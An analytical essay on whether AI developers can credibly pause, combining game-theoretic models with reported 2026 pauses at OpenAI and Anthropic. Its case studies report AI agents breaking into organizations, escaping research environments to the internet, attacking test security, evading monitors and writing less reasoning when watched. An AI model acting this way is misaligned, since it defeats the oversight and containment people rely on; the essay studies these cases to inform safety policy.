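If C is below 212, the developer will want to break a promise to pause when it comes due, so the promise helps only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. When C is 100 and the rival pauses, continuing is worth 14.5 more than pausing, so the penalty would have to be at least 14.5. If the rival continues, it would have to be at least 26.5. Embarrassment may provide part of that penalty, but the law could provide more. Askell and her coauthors think drug companies don't compete by cutting safety because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive for them.

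Above 630, the developer would pause even if it hadn't promised to. A written commitment can still make it measure the danger and prepare the safeguards in advance.

Between 212 and 630, a commitment can change what happens by giving each side assurance, meaning good reason to expect that the other will pause. Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is the better choice if

q(0.13C − 27.5) > (1 − q)(31.5 − 0.05C).

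The left side is the gain from joining a pause, weighted by its probability, and the right side is the loss from pausing alone. A developer has to be at least 79 percent sure that its rival will pause when C is 250, 59 percent sure when C is 300, and 15 percent sure when C is 500.

Askell and her coauthors use a similar comparison to derive five factors that make cooperation more likely: trust (q here), a better outcome if everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for a company that exploits another's cooperation, and a worse outcome if nobody cooperates. A commitment works mainly by increasing trust, but it can do so only if its trigger applies to both developers and each can verify the other's pause.

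It is hard to tell which range real developers are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said, "I think so," and Amodei added, "I would prefer that." Preferring a joint pause to a joint race doesn't distinguish the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma, because in the game a developer has that preference at every value of C. The two differ in whether a developer would stop when the others have stopped, and Hassabis came closer to expressing that willingness.

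In November, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and partly because of AI's benefits. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. His answer would also help a rival estimate q.

### Why private or disputed test results undermine assurance

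Suppose two developers promise to pause when a model crosses the same threshold, but each runs its own tests. One finds that its model has crossed the threshold. C is 300, so it needs to be 59 percent sure that its rival will pause. It thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the rival would pause after a positive result, but only a 60 percent chance that the rival's tests will come out positive at about the same time. That puts q, the chance that the rival pauses, at 54 percent, which is too low, so the developer continues. Both developers may be sincere, but the rival can make the same calculation, which makes it less likely to pause too.

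A developer that never meant to stop can also use disputed tests as an excuse to continue. A company with a C of 150 could sign the same commitment and then read every borderline result as reassuring. Askell and her coauthors warn that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no bright line between keeping it and breaking it. The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its automated R&D threshold shows how easily this can happen.

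In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how much secrecy a joint slowdown can survive. Each firm can change its speed at any time, and "pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The danger of racing, which they summarize as a single rate of disaster, has two cutoffs:

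(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Below the lower cutoff, firms that start level with safety research can't sustain pacing. Above the upper cutoff, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing its behaviour. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the range where trust matters is wider when each firm loses more from its rival's progress.

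In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, so it falls between them. A leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Two firms that start level with safety research and pace together would get 0.40 each. Slowing down alone reduces the leader's profit only slightly in this example, but a profit-maximizing firm still wouldn't do it.

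Between the cutoffs, each firm can deter the other from racing by threatening to race too. The threat is weaker if internal models stay hidden, because a firm can race in secret until it deploys the result. After a delay of L, that firm has a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the fraction of top speed at which safety research moves. At half of top speed, a six-month delay gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When danger is bounded and not too high, pacing fails if the delay exceeds some maximum, but above the upper cutoff, pacing holds however long the delay. Outside evaluators who can see a company's internal models could shorten the delay and so make pacing easier to sustain.

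Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that each firm learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. If the delay tends to be very long, both may race until disaster. If it tends to be shorter, each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

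The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival would ever stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, slightly faster detection can make things worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop. Much faster detection removes this problem. Commitments should therefore require both developers to stop at the same trigger. If every developer promised to delay only once it had strong evidence about its rivals, as Anthropic does when it lacks a clear lead, each might wait for the others.

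An older result seems to imply that developers should share less about their capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. If two teams regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster, and skill matters about as much as cutting corners, the paper's formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability and 67 percent when everyone knows every team's. A leader that knows its rival is close behind takes more risk to stay ahead.

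The risk is higher with more teams. With five, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. With two teams that mind losing only half as much, the risk falls to zero without information and to about 42 percent with it.

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once and can't respond when a rival cuts corners. Firms that can respond benefit from seeing each other's progress. Developers could limit what they share by letting a trusted evaluator confirm that a threshold has been crossed, or that training has stopped, without publishing how close each company is to the next advance.

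### Whether competition can reward caution

Amodei believes competition can also push companies toward caution. His "Race to the Top" relies on recruits, customers, the media and published safety techniques that other companies can adopt. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, and he accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is very real.

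In the two-developer game, a good reputation would raise the payoff of 10 for pausing alone. Before a developer would pause while its rival continued, that payoff would have to reach about 24 when C is 400 and about 41 when C is 100. The second figure is most of what each developer earns when the two are equal. Reputation could plausibly make up for what a developer loses by adding a filter or accepting a short delay, but a long pause would need a much larger gain in reputation.

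Customers may not reward a developer much for pausing. Askell and her coauthors point out that buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Job candidates know more, but Mowshowitz worries that they praise whatever they think will show they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts staff.

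His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so its example encourages others to do the same. He thinks the trade-off is a bad one because the safety standard at the "top" is badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, and Amodei concedes that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. If it does work, a company would lose less influence by pausing than Amodei's argument for staying ahead suggests.

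A recent case supports both men. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Mowshowitz calls the commitments excellent but says the companies have not given the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. OpenAI may have had other reasons to follow, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

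## What developers did when a threshold or an incident called for a pause

In the two-developer game, a developer usually loses by pausing alone. Yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work more than once while competing with each other and with Google. These cases are the best available evidence of what developers do when pausing puts them at a disadvantage, although the cases are few and most of the details come from the companies themselves.

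The same questions apply to each case. What triggered the pause, and did a written threshold require it? Which work stopped, which continued, and how long did the pause last? Could anyone outside the company verify this? What did rivals do in the meantime?

### The Astra decision

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, the company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights. It also put monitors on all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training.

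Of the 2026 cases, OpenAI's handling of its Astra model comes closest to an if-then commitment working as written. Test results prompted concern about the model, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until those safeguards were in place.

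OpenAI also acted before it had proof. It declared that Astra had reached the Critical level on September 1, 25 days later. By then, Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test built around 20 recent ones in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In work led by experts, it had also built a complete attack on a hardened browser. The attack could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. If OpenAI had waited for evidence this strong, it would have spent most of August working on a Critical model without the extra protection.

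It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, pointed out that the framework did not yet specify responses to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of the details when it already had the model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) describes a partial stop. Some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other Astra workloads remained paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

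OpenAI could reasonably say that it had specified enough for the work that continued. But its posts from August and early September don't describe a complete halt, even a short one. Anyone who read the framework as a promise to stop all work on a Critical model would have been disappointed.

### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after rating it Critical and 27 days after its first warning. At the time of the release, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

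OpenAI said that several layers of safeguards together made the risk of severe harm low enough. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also relied on filters, on monitors that could stop a task, and on limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

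OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking something on its own. It used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, to try to get models to attack the security systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs in which it had been told to develop attacks and the usual product safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

OpenAI knew by then that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, gives several reasons for going ahead anyway.

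Astra had evaded monitors mostly in tests where OpenAI had told it to. It showed no sign of hidden reasoning, which suggested that the risk was largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in behavioural tests. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for customers, which took significant computing power.

Two of these reasons depend on each other, which weakens the argument. OpenAI accepts weaker monitoring partly because Astra behaves well in tests, but weaker monitoring makes it harder to tell whether Astra behaves well only because it recognizes the tests.

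Apollo, the outside tester, could not reach a conclusion about Astra from its short round of tests, but this did not delay the release. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. That overstates Apollo's conclusion, which covered only what its own tests could show. OpenAI had other evidence, including the replayed coding tasks.

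### Pauses after incidents

Before the Astra result, OpenAI had already responded to the Hugging Face incident by halting research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided for each workload whether it could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and OpenAI's agents had picked up some of their bad habits during it. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until August 28. OpenAI hasn't said when that hold began, but if it began on July 20, when the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible, it lasted 39 days.

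In its August 18 post, OpenAI gave both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but on September 1 it linked the two-week pause to the incident alone. OpenAI has since described the pause as acting on its commitment to respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping, when it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. The commitment is real, but it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of the risk, and no capability evaluation can trigger it automatically.

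OpenAI reports that the pause was very expensive and delayed its research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Some of this spending probably shortened the Astra restrictions, because the company had already started isolating its research systems when the Astra result came in. A developer starting from nothing might need much longer than 27 days.

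Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer. On July 30, it disclosed that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown Claude breaking into three organizations, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, after two incidents, the company paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Anthropic also halted cyber evaluations with outside partners, though no threshold in its policy triggered either measure.

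OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on October 1.

OpenAI used those 11 days to look for other ways out of its research environments. It had teams of agents try to escape, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Before ending the pause, OpenAI fixed what the agents had found. It said that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. The pause had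 a practical benefit, because OpenAI would otherwise have been training its strongest models on systems from which agents could escape.

OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training, 22 days after its 11-day pause ended. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had reported the day before that they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a separate pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

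### Releases held back

A developer can also finish a model and withhold it from general release. Anthropic did this in April with Mythos Preview, as Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

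Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. By that account, this was the longest delay of the year. It was voluntary, since none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns hacking. The protection was also imperfect, as an unauthorized group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's safety announcements.

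OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, on September 28, during its 11-day pause. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. The model's behaviour stopped the release, and OpenAI did not publicly attribute the decision to a capability threshold. That is encouraging because it suggests that staff who object to a release can sometimes stop it even when no written rule clearly does.

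### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision.

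Anthropic is using the delay to work on alignment, security and monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to these areas and was moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

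Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but it had already released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

Anthropic disclosed in its original prospectus, filed on October 26, that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. No threshold required the delay. Anthropic announced that it had met its automated R&D threshold in its amended prospectus of November 10, at least two weeks after it decided on the delay.

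Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. On LessWrong, one commenter asked whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement.

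The prospectus is better evidence than either comment, because a company that misleads investors in one risks legal trouble. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, though it is otherwise scathing. The embedded evaluators might be able to confirm the details if their access is good enough.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the prospectus had disclosed it five weeks earlier. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes.

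### How much a six-week delay achieves

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the same delay and estimated that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

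Both can be right because they measure different things. Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals. If the company is three months ahead and releases its next model six weeks late, it loses nearly half of that lead.

Lifland asks when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on more than when one training run starts. During the delay, researchers can still find better algorithms and do smaller-scale work. A model whose pretraining begins in January benefits from whatever they have learned since November, so it may reach a given level of ability almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

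A rough calculation makes the difference clearer. Let s be the share of progress toward dangerous capabilities that the company loses while pretraining is on hold. Then

delay to dangerous capabilities ≈ s × 42 days.

If all research stopped, s would be 1 and the company would reach dangerous capabilities 42 days later than it otherwise would. A delay of 2 to 3 days corresponds to an s of about 0.05 to 0.07. This is only a way to interpret the estimate. The group's model simulates the whole course of AI progress, and its results depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

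The two figures fit the two-developer game uncomfortably well, because the pause weakens Anthropic's competitive position considerably and gives everyone very little extra time. The same forecasters expect a longer delay from the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out before it uses a new model for research. They estimate that keeping to this wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

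However, the 2 to 3 days leave out much of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. If a thief could have stolen the new model's weights in December but can't in February, the six weeks were useful even if the model is no less capable. They were also useful if better training data make the model more reliably aligned. In the warning-time formula, the delay gives the company 42 more days to finish safeguards before this model exists, but only a few more days before other work, at Anthropic or elsewhere, produces something equally dangerous.

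Pausing may also set Anthropic back less than Amodei suggests. Another LessWrong commenter observed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount in the autumn. OpenAI's two clearly dated training pauses total 25 days, and it held back some work for longer. If OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has also lost several weeks, Anthropic loses less of its lead.

The evidence from Google gives Amodei's view more support. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and November 18. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

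### How far the pattern holds

| Case in 2026 | What set it off | Did a written threshold require it? | What stopped | What continued | How long | What outsiders could check | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | Hacking ability seen in tests | No | General release | Access for about 50 organizations | About four months | That the public could not use it | Google and Microsoft joined the access program |
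| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident; early evidence on Astra | No | Training of latest models meant for release; largest run | Some work under new controls | Two weeks; largest run until August 28 | The incident, but not the pause | Anthropic paused some training |
| OpenAI restricts Astra | Tests could not rule out Critical | Yes | Work below the new security standard | Work that met the standard | 27 days until release, longer for some runs | The model, in limited tests | Anthropic paused some training |
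| Anthropic pauses some training | Claude's break-ins during tests | No | Higher-risk training environments; outside cyber evaluations | Other training | Several weeks | Little | OpenAI paused some training |
| OpenAI pauses training again | A model reached the internet | No | Training and internal use of frontier models | Escape tests with agents | 11 days | Little | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
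| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behaviour | None cited | Release | Work on other models, from October 1 | Open-ended | That it was not released | Google released Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | A higher standard set by the company | No | Pretraining of next model; some releases | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | A brief disclosure in the prospectus | Google released Gemini 4 models |

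These cases suggest that developers do pause despite competition, but usually for weeks, and more often because of an incident or their own discretion than because a test result crossed a written threshold.

Competition did not prevent the stops. The summer cases are weak evidence of this, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some training at around the same time. OpenAI's September pause is stronger evidence, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after it began and OpenAI stayed paused for nine more days.

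The stops were also short. The developer in the warning-time example needed a 62-day pause at the fastest rate of progress, and none of the completed training pauses with known dates lasted that long. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, but only from general release, and delaying the release of a finished model is far easier than stopping work on the next one.

Astra is the clear counterexample, a case in which a written threshold had an effect. After an evaluation, OpenAI applied restrictions that the framework called for, though no legal order required it to. The restrictions were partial and the release came quickly, but a commitment is supposed to let development continue once the safeguards are ready. Whether they were ready is a fair but separate question.

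Tests also mattered more than the table's threshold column suggests. The developers of Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra kept them off the market because of what they had seen the models do, although the behaviour or ability in question didn't match any threshold the company had promised to act on. Evaluations can therefore influence a developer without a commitment, but outsiders can't predict what the developer will do with the results.

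By contrast, when Anthropic declared its automated R&D threshold met, it had to make a disclosure but did not have to stop anything. It had released two models the day before, and four days before that release METR had reported that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic had already decided to delay pretraining for other reasons.

The list also probably makes developers look more cautious than they are, because companies have more reason to publicize a pause than a decision to continue. Information about incidents can also take months to come out. According to KTVU's timeline, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed it in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

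## How a harder alignment problem changes each check

Most of the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. That may be enough for a developer that only needs to finish a filter or repair its security, but solving an alignment problem could take years. The earlier calculations assumed that a developer can estimate how long its safeguards will take. How well anyone can estimate this depends on how hard alignment is, which also affects what the tests can show and how rivals behave.

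### The easy, intermediate and hard cases

If alignment is easy, the remaining dangers come mostly from misuse, and developers know roughly what safeguards to build. They can have them ready in time, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. A developer that runs late can say what it is waiting for and estimate when it will finish.

In the intermediate case, a pause gives researchers time to find better methods, and the models might do part of the research. In 2023, one safety researcher hoped that developers could contain models of roughly human ability, even ones that were trying to do harm, and use them to speed up alignment research more than thirtyfold. Another expected the speed-ups to be smallest in the most important work.

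That objection matters a lot. Suppose the safeguards need 1,095 days (three years) of unaided work, and models can't help with a share f of it. If the rest goes thirty times faster, the total is

1,095 × (f + (1 − f) / 30) days.

The work takes 37 days if models can help with all of it, 248 days if they can't help with a fifth of it, and 566 days if they can't help with half. The risk continues during this time. The researcher who proposed containment thought it might keep the chance of doom to a "barely acceptable" 1 to 5 percent a year, or 3 to 14 percent over three years, and did not expect it to work for models far more capable than people.

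In the hard case, good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose a developer sees a 25 percent chance that its new model has dangerous goals. A model without such goals passes the behaviour tests 95 percent of the time, and a model with them passes with probability m. If the new model passes, the chance that it has dangerous goals becomes

0.25m / (0.25m + 0.75 × 0.95).

If m is 10 percent, passing lowers the developer's estimate from 25 percent to about 3 percent. If m is 50 percent, the estimate falls to 15 percent, and if m is 90 percent, it falls only to 24 percent. Evaluation awareness raises m. Reading a model's reasoning lowers m, but Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

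The developer also doesn't know which safeguard to wait for. It may be a new theory, as at level 8 of Martin's scale, and nobody can schedule its discovery. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's current delay ends when Anthropic says it is satisfied. This is tolerable while the company has a list of known security flaws to fix. In the hard case it has no such list, and a misaligned model could pass the tests that would satisfy Anthropic.

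| Assumption | Easy case | Intermediate case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer foresaw the threat | Mostly misuse, which experts can describe | Some threats come from the model's own goals | A model may find routes to harm that nobody listed |
| The test can find the capability | Further training usually reveals it | Testers need better methods | A model may hide it |
| The warning comes early enough | Months of work remain | A year or more of work remains | Nobody knows how much work remains |
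| The safeguards can be built | Yes, with known methods | Yes, after research | Perhaps never |
| The developer stops | For a short time | For a long time, with a goal | With no date for resuming |
| Rivals do not cancel the benefit | A company's lead may be enough | Other companies, and perhaps other countries, have to stop too | Every capable country has to stop, possibly for decades |

### How long the pause would have to be

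In the earlier example, the developer had 178 days of warning at a doubling time of 89 days and used up to 120 of them on testing and deciding. If the safeguards take S days, the pause has to last S + 120 − 178 = S − 58 days.

A harder alignment problem may also delay the warning, because a model that hides its ability sets off the alarm late. If the alarm comes one doubling later, at half the dangerous level instead of a quarter, the developer loses 89 days of warning and must pause 89 days longer.

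| Time to build safeguards | Pause with the original warning | Pause with the later warning |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 62 days (2 months) | 151 days (5 months) |
| 365 days | 307 days (10 months) | 396 days (13 months) |
| 1,095 days | 1,037 days (34 months) | 1,126 days (37 months) |

The safeguard times are illustrative. 365 days could represent an intermediate case, and 1,095 days could represent either a difficult intermediate case or a hard case with good luck. If alignment is impossible, the pause never ends.

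In the easy case, a better alarm can replace the pause, but this quickly becomes impractical as S grows. A developer that needs 365 days for safeguards would have to set its alarm a factor of about 44 below the dangerous level to avoid pausing at all. If it needs 1,095 days, the factor is about 13,000. That alarm would go off more than three years before the danger, in response to models that most people would consider harmless.

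Slower progress doesn't help much either. At the 122-day doubling time, safeguards that take 1,095 days still require a pause of 971.

### How much of the pause a lead can cover

StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as writing in November that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company stops for longer than its lead, a rival reaches the dangerous level first.

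If "a few months" means three, the leading company could pause alone for 62 days and still be about a month ahead. It would lose its lead during a 151-day pause, so a late warning makes pausing alone inadequate even when the safeguards take only 120 days. No company could pause alone for 307 days, and Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead would lapse long before the pause ended.

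If every US company stopped, the pause could last as long as the US lead. A 12-month lead would cover the 307 days with about two months to spare, but a six-month lead would run out after roughly 180 days. Neither would cover 396 days, and no lead that Amodei gives comes close to 1,037.

Amodei once hoped for more time to work on safety. In a February 2025 interview reported in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he proposed keeping the US two years ahead of China through export controls and using part of that lead to work on safeguards. A two-year lead would have covered the 396-day pause and left 11 months. He warned that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead.

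US companies might also struggle to stop together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports Amodei's view that the US lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down among themselves.

Slowing down uses up as much of the lead as stopping does for each extra year of safety research. If US companies work at half speed for two years, they make one year's progress and gain one extra year for safety research. A rival that continues at full speed closes the gap by a year, as it would if they stopped for a year.

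But the rival might not continue at full speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the US closely. They train on the outputs of US models and use methods that US companies have already proved, so they would have less to follow if US companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would lose some of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it restricted computing power or the use of AI in research, and might lose almost none if it held back releases.

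This is a good reason to doubt that China would continue at its present speed, but it doesn't show that the US could stop for 13 months. Chinese developers already have whatever they learned from existing US models, so a US pause would deprive them only of new help. ChinaTalk also considers restrictions and delayed releases, neither of which is a complete halt. Even if the US could safely pause for 14 months, that would be long enough only for the shorter pauses in the table.

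### Amodei and the AI Futures Project on the time needed

Amodei writes that risks can never be zero but that with the right choices "we can make them very small". In September he thought that having even one or two extra years to work on alignment before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. His view is closest to the intermediate case, in which time and careful work solve the problem.

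But the upper end of that estimate is two years, twice the longest lead over China that he gives. So his plan depends on China slowing down too, on the US increasing its lead, or on alignment needing less time than he allows for. His September plan does include global coordination as its last step, along with tight export controls.

The AI Futures Project thinks he needs far more time. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The group therefore wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insists on racing, the US would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes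 the group's preferred plan, in which the US and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years and check that nobody cheats. Reed, the columnist, thinks the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale, because it needs world leaders to put aside politics and self-interest.

This disagreement is mostly about S, the time the safeguards take, and neither side can establish its value. Mowshowitz says that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that competent work and moderate caution will make AI safe, and that Amodei has to believe this because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. That criticism is fair. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but this supports Amodei only if later systems fail in similar ways. Lifland's post likewise gives no calculation to support "many years".

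Even the measures that Amodei recommends would gain little time compared with the longer pauses. The AI Futures Project estimates that if developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each model improvement in AI research, full automation of that research would come about two months later, which is roughly the shortest pause in the table. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait extremely short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The six waits would total 84 days, which would be useful in the easy case but almost useless if the safeguards take three years.

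### Hubinger's case for a pause with conditions

If nobody knows how long the safeguards will take, a developer can still promise to wait for a result instead of a date. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic alignment researcher who helped draft the company's first scaling policy, argued for this in 2023. He saw scaling policies as the right way to pause because everyone would know what condition would end the pause, and he was "not even sure what it would mean" to pause without one. He also thought governments would accept specific, risk-based rules more readily than a general call to stop, and that companies would give up possible future profits more readily than present ones.

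His plan depends on the difference between what a model can do and what it would choose to do. He thought careful further training would let testers reliably measure whether a model was capable of taking over. A model too weak to take over doesn't pose that danger, whatever its goals are. Developers could therefore keep scaling while tests showed their models were too weak, and governments could make the policies compulsory in the meantime.

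Once a model might be capable of takeover, the developer needs evidence about its goals, and Hubinger said nobody knew how to get it. He wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap there, which he hoped researchers would fill with tests of whether a developer understands a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. A developer that couldn't pass would have to stop scaling and move its resources into interpretability, the study of those inner workings.

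This is a good plan in the easy and intermediate cases, because the capability tests give researchers time and the block gives developers a strong reason to fund the missing research. In the hard case, the plan produces the indefinite stop that is needed, provided that the block holds.

Hubinger's critics doubted that it would. One argued that testing for every problem people have thought of can't rule out others. Hubinger replied that a real test of understanding would force developers to find those too. Another critic worried that the demand for measurable criteria would lead people to measure whatever was easy. Neuroscientists, this critic said, record reaction times and brain activity and say they are studying attention, but many will admit in private that they don't know what attention is. AI companies under similar pressure might adopt tests that only appear to measure understanding.

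Hubinger answered that it was unfair to reject his plan for assuming a solution to an unsolved problem, because every story in which AI goes well has to assume one. This is a reasonable defence against someone with a rival plan, but it is less helpful to a reader deciding whether to rely on a commitment. That reader needs to know what happens if no one develops the missing test, and can ask this without having a better plan.

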